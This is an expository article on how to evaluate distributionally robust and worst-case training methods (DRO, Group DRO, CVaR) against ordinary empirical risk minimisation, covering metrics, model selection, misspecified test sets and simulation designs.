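# How to Evaluate Worst-Case and Distributionally Robust Generalisation Methods

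## What robust training methods aim at and what an evaluation must fix

Distributionally robust training is a family of machine-learning methods for producing models that stay accurate when the data change, which ordinary models often do not. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) gives two examples: chest X-ray classifiers that relied on physical features of the scanner and failed at new hospitals, and hate-speech detectors that treated dialect as evidence of hate. These models had learned a spurious correlation, an association that helps prediction on the training data but can fail or reverse elsewhere. The paper compares 22 methods designed to address this one kind of failure. The choice of test can determine which method comes out best.

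### The worst case as a training objective

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function ℓ measures how wrong a model's prediction is on one example, and ERM picks the parameters θ that give the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

If a model fails on one example in twenty, and those examples all come from the same kind of patient, its average score barely changes. The usual test, in which researchers set aside a random part of the data before training and score the model on it afterwards, hides the same failure. In such a random held-out split, the evaluation distribution (the one that supplies the test examples) is the same as the training distribution, so the test is in-distribution (ID). A test on data from a different distribution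 is out-of-distribution (OOD).

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the average with a worst case over a set of distributions, the uncertainty set 𝒬:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

The inner part of the formula gives a model's highest average loss on any distribution in 𝒬. The outer part selects the model for which that loss is lowest. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) trace this idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

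Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that if the test distribution lies inside DRO's uncertainty set, the model's expected loss on it cannot exceed the worst-case loss over the set. This bound does not apply outside the set. They also concede that for shifts short of the worst case, nothing in the formulation guarantees a better result than ERM. ERM can therefore outperform DRO on a test distribution inside the uncertainty set without contradicting the theory.

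### What goes into the uncertainty set

What a method is robust to therefore depends on 𝒬. One common choice is a ball containing all distributions within a fixed distance, the radius, of the empirical distribution of the training data. When the radius is zero, the ball contains only that empirical distribution, and the method reduces to ERM.

The other distributions in the ball depend on how one measures distance. With an f-divergence, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they can only reweight examples that already occur, for instance by making rare cases common. Wasserstein distance measures how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another, so a Wasserstein ball also includes distributions with examples that the training data lack, such as slightly altered images. The choice of distance therefore changes which shifts a method aims to withstand, and there are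 many formulations to choose from. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) include 14 in their software library, *DRO*.

A different choice is every subpopulation above a given size. Let α be that size as a fraction of the whole, say 10%. The worst such subpopulation consists of the α share of cases with the highest losses, and the average loss over it is the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta+\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell(\theta;x,y)-\eta,\ 0)\big]\Big\}$$

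Only losses above the cut-off η contribute. Suppose a model has ten test cases, eight with a loss of 0.1, one with a loss of 1 and one with a loss of 3. Its average loss is 0.48. Its CVaR at α = 20% is the average of the two worst cases, which is 2, and at α = 10% it is 3. At α = 100%, CVaR equals the average loss, so lowering α shifts the objective from ERM towards the few worst cases. The losses determine which cases make up the bad subpopulation, so nobody has to specify it in advance.

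That freedom has a price. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, warn that a broad set such as a divergence ball can produce overly pessimistic models, which prepare for worst cases that would never occur. Their alternative is to name the groups beforehand and let 𝒬 contain every mixture of them. If $P_1,\dots,P_m$ are the distributions of the m groups, 𝒬 holds every $\sum_g q_g P_g$ whose weights $q_g$ are non-negative and add up to one. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average never exceeds its largest member, so the worst mixture always puts all its weight on a single group. The whole problem reduces to

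$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big]$$

which is Group DRO. The matching metric is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy a model reaches on any named group. The method needs a group label on every training example, and it offers nothing to a group that nobody thought to name.

### Two models and two groups

An invented example shows how these definitions affect a test. In a two-class task, a majority group makes up 90% of the data and a minority group 10%. Model A, trained normally, classifies 97% of the majority and 60% of the minority correctly. Model B, trained with a robust method, gets 93% of the majority and 80% of the minority right.

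On a random held-out split, A scores 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 60 = 93.3% and B scores 0.9 × 93 + 0.1 × 80 = 91.7%, so A ranks first. On worst-group accuracy, B ranks first, with 80% to A's 60%. This is a rank reversal, in which two methods change places when the evaluation distribution or the metric changes. These numbers are invented, but they resemble published results. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Sagawa and colleagues got 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy from ordinary training, against 93.2% and 86.0% from Group DRO with early stopping.

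A is 4 points ahead on the majority and B is 20 points ahead on the minority. If the minority share is m, the models tie overall when 4(1 − m) = 20m, so their ranking flips at m = 4/24, or one sixth.

| Minority share of the test set | Model A | Model B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random split) | 93.3% | 91.7% | A |
| 15% | 91.5% | 91.1% | A |
| 16.7% | 90.8% | 90.8% | tie |
| 25% | 87.8% | 89.8% | B |
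| 50% | 78.5% | 86.5% | B |
| 100% | 60.0% | 80.0% | B |

The test set in the 15% row is shifted, since its share of minority examples is 1.5 times that of the training data. Both models score lower on it than on the random split, as expected under a shift, but A still scores higher than B overall. A reader who saw only the two overall scores would conclude that the robust method, B, had failed, even though it is 20 points better on the minority examples it was designed to handle.

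The example also shows that "worst case" can refer to more than one test. Suppose we ignore the group labels and score each model on the 10% of the random split where it does worst. Model A gets 6.7% of all cases wrong, so its worst 10% contains all of those mistakes and has an error rate of 67%. Model B gets 8.3% wrong, so the error rate on its worst 10% is 83%. Model A is ahead again, this time on a worst-case metric. On the worst 5%, both models have an error rate of 100%, so the test cannot distinguish them.

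Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that for f-divergence balls in general, the worst-case error rate ranks classifiers exactly as the ordinary error rate does, until the worst case reaches 100% and the classifiers tie. An adversary who can reweight individual examples freely puts as much weight as possible on the mistakes, and since every mistake counts equally, only their number matters. CVaR computed on the loss can still reverse a ranking, because losses differ in size.

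Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by forcing all examples in a group to share one weight. They compared ERM with a method that minimises this grouped worst case, over 50 random splits of each dataset. In ten of their twelve comparisons, ERM had the lower ordinary error and the grouped method had the lower worst-case error. On the adult dataset, for instance, ERM had an ordinary error of 15.3% and the grouped method 18.7%, but under the worst reweighting of the classes ERM's error was 30.4% and the grouped method's was 19.1%. Plain f-divergence DRO did poorly on both error measures. But when they measured the loss used in training instead of the error, each of the three methods did best on the objective it had minimised.

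### The parts of an evaluation protocol

An evaluation protocol must fix the evaluation distribution, the metric, the data for model selection, the baselines, and the number of seeds and datasets. Each of these can determine which of two methods ranks higher, so a result is hard to interpret if any of them is left open. Bell and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric, so the same images with a different metric are a different benchmark.

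The choice of evaluation distribution also matters outside the standard image datasets. Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained models to locate people in underground mines from their phones' magnetic readings. On matched configurations, a random split gave scores 0.14 higher (out of 1) than a test on phones absent from training, and 0.41 higher than a test on people absent from training. Part of the difference came from leakage, because overlapping stretches of one recording could end up in both the training and test sets. The ranking of input formats on the random split also did not predict their ranking on the harder tests. Platte and colleagues now report the random split only as an upper bound.

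A less obvious leak can come from pretraining. In domain generalisation, a model trains on several sources of data and is tested on an unseen one, but most image models start from weights already trained on a huge collection of pictures. If that collection contained pictures like those in the test domain, the domain was not really unseen. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of the task does not mention these weights, and also criticises the reliance on a single test domain.

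Model selection is easy to overlook. It includes the choice of hyperparameters and stopping point, and the data used to make that choice. Models A and B could be two stopping points of the same training run. A researcher who selects on average accuracy over a random validation set will keep A, while one who selects on worst-group accuracy will keep B, and both will report their results under the same method name. For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that an algorithm without a selection strategy is incomplete.

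Selecting a method's settings on the test distribution would give it information that the evaluation is supposed to withhold. Duchi and Namkoong propose a selection procedure for when the groups are unknown. They sort the training examples by the value to be predicted, cut them into five equal groups, hold out a fifth of each, and choose the radius and divergence with the lowest loss on the worst of the five held-out parts. These parts stand in for the real subpopulations, and they worked reasonably well in the authors' simulations. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation practice, lists a related safeguard, which is to keep tuning data separate from development data, because repeated use of one set gradually fits the method to it.

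The baseline in nearly every comparison is ERM, and it needs the same care as the method under test. If a robust method gets fifty hyperparameter trials and ERM gets one, the comparison mostly measures the difference in tuning budget. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) starts from the claim that gains in earlier work on images came largely from inconsistent protocols. Its benchmark keeps the network, data splits, hyperparameters and model selection constant across nine methods and six datasets.

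Chance also affects the scores. A random test set of 1,000 examples from the two-group population contains about 100 minority examples, so the standard error is 4 points on B's 80% and nearly 5 on A's 60%. A 20-point gap is large enough to survive that noise, but a 5-point gap would not be. In the 15% row of the table, A's lead of 0.4 points is less than half the standard error of either score on 1,000 examples, so a second draw of test examples could easily put B first. Training adds more noise because the random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. Platte and colleagues cite work by Bouthillier and others in which variation between repeated runs regularly overturned the ranking of methods. They also describe a configuration of their own whose runs fell into two clusters. Its mean passed the test decisively, but the bottom 5% of runs scored less than a tenth of what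 guessing would have achieved. Those bottom runs are surely the ones that matter for a worst-case claim.

Running more seeds does not help if the dataset is unusual. Bell and colleagues used published worst-group accuracies and found that the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image dataset, and that the methods' scores on the two datasets were negatively correlated. Ranking methods by their average score would not reflect how they rank on either dataset.

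### Misspecified test sets

A misspecified test set is presented as a test of robustness but lacks the shift that the methods are meant to withstand. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) uses the term and derives formal conditions for a well-specified test set. For a test presented as measuring the worst case, it helps to use the term slightly more broadly and distinguish three faults, because they have different remedies.

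The harmful shift may be absent from the test set or too weak, as in the test set with 15% minority examples. Something similar may have happened when Duchi and Namkoong trained digit classifiers on handwritten digits mixed with a small share of typed ones, then tested them on typed digits. The robust model usually did better than ERM, by up to 9 points on the digit 9, but the effect was often small. With no typed digits in training, it did worse than ERM on the digit 6 (38.4% errors against 35.6%). Duchi and Namkoong suspect that their test data differed from the worst case their method prepares for.

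Bell and colleagues propose a check for this fault: the accuracy of ordinary training (ERM) must differ clearly between groups on the benchmark. The standard deviation of ERM's accuracy across groups was 12.65 points on Waterbirds but only 0.65 on ImageNetBG, a dataset about image backgrounds, where no group did much worse than the others. The 15% test set would still pass this check, since A's accuracy differs by 37 points between the groups. Its fault is in the group proportions, which can be addressed by reporting each group separately or varying the shares. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) varies the shares, using test sets that range from 90% of people above an education threshold to 90% below it.

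Another fault is to test a method on a shift its designers never claimed it would handle. Suppose the test photographs in the two-group example all come from a new camera. B was trained to guard against any mixture of the two named groups, but photographs from a new camera are not such a mixture, so either model might do better. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes two kinds of shift. In a diversity shift, the test data come from a region of inputs that training never covered, but the process that generates the data stays the same. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation from the training data changes or reverses. A method designed to handle one kind can fail on the other and still do what it was designed to do.

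A method designed for shifts under a particular distance should likewise be judged under that distance. *Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (2021) scored ERM, f-divergence DRO and Wasserstein DRO under both an f-divergence worst case and a Wasserstein one. Under large Wasserstein shifts, the Wasserstein method did much better than the f-divergence method, as expected. The f-divergence method still beat ERM there, so a method can protect against shifts outside the set it was designed for, and testing it on such shifts can be useful. For example, a hospital with a new scanner wants to know which model reads its scans best, whatever shifts each method was designed for. But a poor result for Group DRO on those scans would not show that it fails to protect named groups.

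The remaining fault is examples that no model can solve. In one of Duchi and Namkoong's simulations, each label is wrong with a probability of 10%, and nothing in the input reveals which ones. The best possible classifier then has a 10% error rate, and its worst tenth consists entirely of mislabelled examples, which are exactly what a search for hard cases will find. In the two-group example, if a coin flip set the labels of half the minority test examples, A would score 55% on the minority and B 65%. B's lead would shrink from 20 points to 10, and the minority share at which the order flips would rise from one sixth to two sevenths. If every minority label were wrong, A would score 40% and B 20%, so the worse model would score higher.

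Low scores from every method do not prove this fault, since the examples may just be unsolved so far. Bell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a benchmark on which all methods score alike may be a valid one that every method fails. A reference model with extra information can help distinguish faulty examples from unsolved ones. Duchi and Namkoong include one in their two-group simulation, an estimator that knows each example's group and the true relationship within that group. If even such a model does badly, the examples are probably at fault.

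This does not mean that every test should be a worst case. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* concludes that the choice between typical and deliberately hard examples depends on the purpose of the evaluation. The two kinds of test conflict only if they rank different methods first. When and how often that happens is an empirical question, because it depends on how much accuracy real robust methods lose on common cases, how much they gain on rare ones, and how many rare cases the test contains.

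## Robust and ordinary training compared without a shift and under a controlled shift

The simplest way to compare a robust method with ERM is to train both on the same data and score them on fresh data from the same distribution. ERM should have the advantage, because it minimises a sample version of what this test measures, while DRO minimises something else. Robust methods sometimes score better anyway, which could be due to robustness, luck in the training sample, or some other difference between the methods.

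### What theory predicts for fresh data

Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, proved that, under certain conditions, a large enough sample leaves DRO no room to improve on ERM. Let Z(θ) be the expected loss of a model with parameters θ on the distribution that supplied the training data, and let θ\* be the best possible parameters. The optimality gap of a trained model is

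$$G(\hat\theta)=Z(\hat\theta)-Z(\theta^*)$$

This is the price of having a sample instead of the whole distribution. It varies with the sample, so a comparison of two methods needs a rule for ranking random quantities. Lam's rule is second-order stochastic dominance, under which ERM is at least as good as a rival if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(G_{\text{ERM}})\big]\le\mathbb{E}\big[u(G_{\text{rival}})\big]$$

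for every function u that is non-decreasing and convex. Non-decreasing means that a larger gap never counts as better. Convex means that an erratic gap never counts as better than a steady one with the same mean. Setting u(g) = g compares average gaps, and u(g) = g² compares average squared gaps. The rule also covers the average gap over the unluckiest 5% of training samples. A method that wins under this rule therefore wins on all these criteria at once.

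The theorem covers methods with a tuning parameter λ, such as the radius of an uncertainty set or the weight of a penalty, that reduce to ERM at λ = 0. It assumes that λ shrinks to zero as the sample size n grows. Its main condition is smoothness. Small changes in the data or in λ must move the solution in proportion, so that for large n

$$\hat\theta_\lambda-\theta^*\approx\frac{Y}{\sqrt n}+\lambda b$$

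where Y is normally distributed sampling noise with mean zero and b is a fixed direction in which the method pulls the solution. Near its minimum, Z is roughly a quadratic bowl with curvature matrix H. Writing a for λ√n, the gap becomes

$$n\,G(\hat\theta_\lambda)\approx\tfrac12Y^\top HY+\tfrac12a^2\,b^\top Hb+a\,b^\top HY$$

ERM has only the first term. The second term is a fixed, non-negative penalty. The third can help or hurt, but it averages to zero for any given ERM gap because Y and −Y are equally likely and give the same first term. The robust method therefore adds a penalty and some noise, which both count against it under the dominance rule. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, both additions vanish and the methods tie. If it shrinks more slowly, the penalty dominates and ERM wins by a growing factor.

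With a single parameter and H, b, a and the variance of Y all equal to 1, the scaled gap has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5 under ERM, and mean 1 and variance 1.5 under the robust method. The robust method still has the smaller gap whenever Y is below −0.5, which happens in 31% of samples. A researcher with one training set would therefore see the method that is worse on average do better almost one time in three, however large the test set.

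Lam applies the theorem to f-divergence balls and, for losses that are convex in the data, to Wasserstein balls. The theorem also covers penalties such as the one in ridge regression. This is consistent with the known result that a well-chosen ridge penalty reduces the average error, because the reduction is of order 1/n², which is negligible next to ERM's gap of order 1/n. The penalty also adds fluctuations of order 1/n^1.5. With n = 100, these orders are 0.0001 for the reduction, 0.01 for the gap and 0.001 for the fluctuations.

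These conditions exclude much of modern machine learning, including most neural networks, because the sample must be large relative to the number of parameters. Lam also lists small samples and non-smooth problems as cases where other methods can beat ERM. In some non-smooth problems, ERM's gap shrinks only as fast as 1/√n, while DRO with a χ²-divergence can reach 1/n. The theorem also doesn't apply under a shift, because it covers only the gap on the distribution that produced the training data.

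The assumption that λ shrinks also matters. In Duchi and Namkoong's account, a radius that shrinks in proportion to 1/n suits someone who wants good performance on the original distribution and is guarding against sampling error. Protection against a real shift requires a fixed radius, because the difference between a hospital's old and new scanners does not shrink as the training set grows. With a fixed radius, DRO generally converges to a different model from ERM, and more data will not remove its disadvantage on a random held-out split. One exception is a correct linear model whose noise is symmetric with a single peak. The same parameters then minimise both the average and the worst-case squared loss, so there is no trade-off in the limit.

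### Small samples and repeated experiments

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, start from the observation that DRO sometimes earns a higher expected reward than ERM on fresh data. (SAA, for sample average approximation, is the name for ERM in operations research.) They ask whether some method can always do so. Let δ be the degree of robustness, with δ = 0 for ERM. For small δ, the expected reward on fresh data is approximately

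$$R(\delta)\approx R(0)+\frac{r}{n}\,\delta-\frac{c}{2}\,\delta^2$$

The positive constant c reflects how much performance worsens as δ pulls the solution away from the optimum. The constant r, which can be positive or negative, mostly reflects how δ changes the solution's variability from sample to sample. The best choice is δ = r/(cn), which gains r²/(2cn²) over ERM. A little robustness therefore helps when r is positive. If r is negative, the best δ is also negative, which means optimising for favourable distributions instead of harmful ones. Gotoh and colleagues call this distributionally optimistic optimisation.

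This agrees with Lam's theorem. Doubling the sample halves ERM's shortfall from the optimum but cuts the possible gain over ERM to a quarter, so the gain matters only when data are scarce.

An inventory example from Gotoh and colleagues shows that a test on fresh data without a shift can rank the least robust approach first. A seller buys stock at 9 per unit and sells it at 10, and unsold stock is worthless. Demand is usually a little above 250, but one time in ten it falls below 250, by 60 on average. Over 5,000 simulated datasets of 30 observations each, ERM earned an average of 189 on fresh demand. No robust setting did better, while the best optimistic setting earned 193. Yet optimistic solutions are always more sensitive than ERM to errors in the assumed distribution, as Gotoh and colleagues also prove for smooth problems.

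Researchers in this field deal with sampling luck by repeating the whole experiment. Shapiro, Zhou and Lin (2023), in *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, follow the usual protocol. They draw 200 datasets from a known distribution, give every method the same datasets, and calculate the mean μ and variance v of the cost of each resulting decision under the true distribution. With K = 200 replications, the reported figures are

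$$\hat\mu=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\mu_j,\qquad \hat v=\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}v_j+\frac1{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K}(\mu_j-\hat\mu)^2$$

The first part of the variance comes from chance in future demand, and the second from chance in the training data.

Their own method fits a parametric model by Bayesian updating, puts a Kullback–Leibler ball around the model for each plausible parameter value, and averages the resulting worst cases. In one experiment, a newsvendor must choose an order size after seeing 5 or 20 past demands. The model is deliberately misspecified, assuming an exponential distribution when demand follows a truncated normal. Lower values are better in every column.

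| Method | Mean cost, 5 observations | Variance, 5 observations | Mean cost, 20 observations | Variance, 20 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 36.77 | 1,082 | 32.20 | 754 |
| Bayesian average, no worst case | 35.81 | 1,119 | 32.22 | 833 |
| Bayesian DRO, smallest radius | 36.16 | 824 | 33.22 | 601 |
| Bayesian DRO, largest radius | 43.14 | 802 | 38.62 | 479 |
| Best order if demand distribution is known | 30.96 | 641 | 30.96 | 641 |

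With 5 observations, Bayesian DRO with the smallest radius has a lower mean cost than ERM. With 20, it has a higher one. That looks like robustness paying off on small samples, but the second row suggests another explanation. The Bayesian average uses the same model without any worst case, and its mean cost is lower than that of Bayesian DRO at both sample sizes. The advantage over ERM with 5 observations seems to come from the parametric model, which steadies the estimate even though it is wrong. What the worst case adds is lower variance, at a small cost in the mean. A comparison with ERM alone would have credited robustness with the work of the model. (The lead over ERM is also only 0.6, about the size of the uncertainty that Shapiro and colleagues report for these means.)

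Researchers disagree about how much the lower variance is worth. In earlier work, Gotoh, Kim and Lim treat it as the main benefit of DRO, because a little robustness reduces the variance of the loss much faster than it raises the mean. Lam replies that if a decision applies to many future cases, their costs average out and the variance hardly matters. This is true of variance from future demand, but not of variance from the sample used to choose the order size, because a newsvendor who keeps using an order size based on an unlucky sample bears the extra cost every day. Reporting the two parts of the variance separately would therefore help, although both matter for a decision made only once.

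None of these replications contains a shift, because the test demand comes from the same distribution as the training demand. A low variance here is therefore evidence of stability under sampling, but little evidence of what would happen if customers changed their habits.

### Why a worst-case error rate can repeat the ordinary one

Replacing the average error with a worst case on the same test data, though a natural remedy, can fail completely for classifiers. Hu and colleagues proved that the worst-case error over an f-divergence ball ranks classifiers exactly as their ordinary error does, a result that can be derived in a few lines.

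Under the 0-1 loss, a mistake costs 1 and a correct answer costs 0. Suppose a classifier has error rate e, and an adversary reweights the test examples to make the weighted error, w, as high as possible. The weights must average 1, and their divergence from equal weights must not exceed the radius ρ. Since all mistakes cost the same, favouring some over others would use up divergence without raising the error. The adversary therefore gives every mistake the weight w/e and every correct answer the weight (1 − w)/(1 − e). The constraint becomes

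$$D(w\,\|\,e)=e\,f\!\left(\frac{w}{e}\right)+(1-e)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-w}{1-e}\right)\le\rho$$

where f is the convex function that defines the divergence. The classifier enters this expression only through e.

The worst-case error rises with e. If a second classifier has an error rate e′ between e and w, then D(w‖e′) is smaller than D(w‖e), because the divergence is convex in its second argument and equals zero when that argument is w. The adversary can therefore raise the second classifier's error to w without using the whole radius, and can use the rest to push the error higher. The worst-case error keeps rising with e until it reaches 1, after which all classifiers tie.

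CVaR over the worst fifth of cases turns error rates of 5% and 8% into 25% and 40%, because that fifth contains all the mistakes of any classifier with an error rate below 20%. With a Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.5, the same 5% and 8% become about 38% and 45%. The worst-case error rates are higher, but the order of the classifiers never changes. A paper that reports such a worst case next to ordinary accuracy has reported the same result twice, and a researcher who uses it to select hyperparameters will select the ones with the best ordinary accuracy.

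A related problem arises in training because classifiers minimise a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss, for the 0-1 loss, which is hard to minimise directly. The adversary then gives more weight to examples with higher losses. At a solution, this has the same effect on the gradient as ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to large errors. For binary classification, Hu and colleagues prove that every stationary point of f-divergence DRO is also a stationary point of ERM with some steeper loss. Training with the steeper loss still targets the best classifier for the training distribution, but it is more sensitive to outliers. This probably explains why plain f-divergence DRO did badly in their experiments even on tests that favour robustness. On the satimage dataset, its ordinary error was 30.8%, against 25.2% for ERM, and its error under the worst reweighting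 of the classes was 47.9%, against 39.5%.

The theorem depends on all mistakes having the same size. When their sizes differ, average and worst-case loss can rank models differently. Suppose one regression model has a loss of 1 on each of ten cases, and another has a loss of 0.5 on eight cases and 2.5 on two. The second model has the lower average loss, 0.9 against 1, but the higher loss on its worst fifth of cases, 2.5 against 1.

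With such losses, DRO can protect groups even without group labels. Duchi and Namkoong prove this for the simple problem of choosing one point to represent observations from several groups, where the loss is the squared distance. Suppose 90% of the observations scatter around 0 and 10% around 10. ERM chooses the overall mean, 1. As the fraction α in CVaR shrinks towards zero, the robust choice moves to 5, halfway between the groups. The squared distance to the minority's centre falls from 81 to 25, while the squared distance to the majority's centre rises from 1 to 25. That is a large increase for 90% of the population, so the robust method would score much worse than ERM on a random held-out split.

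The theorem also fails if examples in the same group must share a weight, because the adversary can then no longer pick out individual mistakes. For one common divergence, the average squared deviation of the weights from 1, and a radius that is not too large, Hu and colleagues show that the worst-case error has a simple form:

$$R_{\text{group}}=R+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p_z\,(R_z-R)^2}$$

R is the ordinary error, $p_z$ is the share of group z, and $R_z$ is the error in that group. The second term measures how unevenly the errors fall across groups. In the earlier two-group example, model A has an ordinary error of 6.7% and a spread of 11.1 points, and model B has 8.3% and 3.9 points. A ranks first up to a radius of about 0.05, and B does beyond it. At that radius, the adversary has raised the minority's share from one tenth to one sixth. The ranking flipped at the same share when the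 test set's composition varied.

Hu and colleagues suggest this quantity as a metric for robust classification, and it does separate the methods in their experiments. But their test used the same groups, divergence and radius of 0.5 as the robust training, so it contained exactly the shift the method was trained to handle. The results show that the method works as designed, but they don't show how well it would work if the user had chosen the wrong groups.

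### Rotating the true rule

A simulation allows a gentler approach, in which the researcher increases a shift step by step and watches the ranking change. Duchi and Namkoong's simulation compares ERM with DRO for several f-divergences, which they index by a number k > 1. For these divergences the worst-case loss has a dual formula, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number η:

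$$\mathcal{R}_k(\theta)=\min_{\eta}\Big\{c_k(\rho)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-\eta,0)^{k_*}\big]^{1/k_*}+\eta\Big\}$$

with

$$k_*=\frac{k}{k-1},\qquad c_k(\rho)=\big(1+k(k-1)\rho\big)^{1/k}$$

As in the formula for CVaR, only losses above the cut-off η count. The power $k_*$ gives extra weight to the largest of these losses. CVaR is the limiting case where k goes to infinity and $k_*$ equals 1. At the same radius, a smaller k gives a larger uncertainty set and a more conservative model.

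For the ten losses used earlier to explain CVaR (eight of 0.1, one of 1 and one of 3), the formula with k = 2 and ρ = 0.5 gives a worst-case loss of 1.36, compared with an average of 0.48. The adversary gives the largest loss a weight of 3.9, the next 1.6 and each of the small ones 0.57. CVaR over the worst fifth would have given the small losses no weight.

The simulation draws inputs with five normally distributed coordinates. It splits them into two classes using a true parameter vector that points in a random direction, then flips 10% of the labels at random. Each method trains on 100 examples using the hinge loss, which is zero for a confident correct answer and grows with the size of an error. The robust methods use a radius of 0.5 and k = 1.5, 2 or 4. To test the methods, Duchi and Namkoong rotate the true vector by angles from 0° to 180° and draw 100,000 new examples at each angle.

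With no rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss. Under large rotations the order reversed, and the most cautious method (k = 1.5) had the lowest loss. The result at 0° agrees with Lam's theorem, although 100 training points are few and the hinge loss is not smooth. The reversal confirms that the robust methods trade some performance on the original distribution for better performance elsewhere.

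The angle of rotation determines whether the test shift is one the methods were built to withstand. A rotation by s degrees changes the correct class for a share s/180 of the inputs. For those inputs, one label becomes nine times as likely as before and the other a ninth as likely, so the divergence from the training distribution grows in proportion to s. At a radius of 0.5, the set around the training distribution includes rotations of up to about 2° for k = 4, 25° for k = 2 and 39° for k = 1.5. Beyond 39°, none of the three methods has a guarantee, so the worst-case bound does not explain their advantage under large rotations.

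Large rotations are also a strange test of robustness, because at 180° the task is the opposite of the original one. A classifier that had learned the original rule perfectly would have an error rate of 10% at 0°, 50% at 90° and 90% at 180°. A model with no information about the rotation can best limit its loss at 180° by keeping its outputs close to zero, and one that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of exactly 1 at every angle. Part of the robust models' lead probably comes from smaller outputs, which incur less hinge loss when they are wrong. Smaller outputs don't lower the error rate, so the same simulation scored on error rate might show a smaller reversal, or none.

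A second simulation by Duchi and Namkoong has no shift and changes only the metric. They generate 2,000 training examples for a regression in which one input has an additional effect when its value is in the top 5%. ERM fits the common cases and does badly on the rare ones. As the radius increased from 0.001 to 4.5, the 90th percentile of the loss fell and the average loss rose slightly. Here a random held-out split was enough to show the benefit of robust training, provided that the researcher looked at the tail of the losses and used a loss in which errors differ in size. (The tail of a fixed model's losses can also serve as an estimate of its performance on its worst subpopulation.)

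### Choosing the radius

In all these comparisons, the radius determines how much average performance a method gives up, so the results of a DRO test depend partly on how the radius was chosen. Ordinary cross-validation, which scores each candidate on random held-out parts of the training data, is a poor way to choose it because it measures performance without a shift. ERM tends to win there, so cross-validation will usually push the radius towards zero. The selected model then differs little from ERM, and a later test under a shift shows no benefit from robustness.

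Duchi and Namkoong advise making the validation sets deliberately unequal. One way, which they use, is to sort examples by outcome and select on the worst of five held-out parts. Another is to tune on a small sample from a group known to be harder than average, if one is available. In their simulations, the second method worked well even for rare groups far from the one used for tuning. Both methods are heuristics, and Duchi and Namkoong describe the right choice of divergence and radius as an open problem.

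Hu and colleagues suggest examining the two terms of their group formula, the ordinary error and the unevenness across groups. The user can estimate both by cross-validation and increase the radius until a further reduction in unevenness is no longer worth the rise in ordinary error. This makes the trade-off visible, but it needs group labels.

Another rule is to make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution. Shapiro and colleagues tried this in the newsvendor experiment by estimating the distance between the data and the fitted model. With 5 observations, the rule gave an average radius of 0.58, and the newsvendor ordered 26 units when the best order was 17.4. The mean cost was 43.14, shown in the "largest radius" row of the table. They show that, when the model is nearly right, half that radius is enough for the worst-case cost to be an upper bound on the true cost, but in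 the experiment even half was too cautious. The rule that had the lowest mean cost uses the smallest ball containing some distribution for which ERM's solution would be optimal, and it gave a radius of 0.07.

A larger set also makes the worst case harder to estimate because it depends on a few extreme losses. For k of 2 or more, Duchi and Namkoong show that the error in the worst-case objective shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. For k = 1.5, the error shrinks as 1/∛n, so halving it takes eight times as much. They also prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than logarithmic factors. A disappointing result from a very conservative method on a small training set may therefore be due as much to a lack of data as to a poor choice of objective.

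### Many shifted test sets

An evaluation can combine the repeated-sample protocol with the controlled shift by scoring each model on many shifted test sets and reporting both the average and the spread. Giovannelli, Tan and Vicente (2026) evaluate their method this way in *Stochastic set-valued optimization and its application to robust learning*. Their training minimises both the average of the lowest losses and the average of the highest losses (CVaR), rather than a single average loss. This produces a range of trade-offs between the two, from which they pick the point where the trade-off curve bends most sharply. They report that the resulting models were more robust than ERM and varied less across shifted tests, with competitive accuracy.

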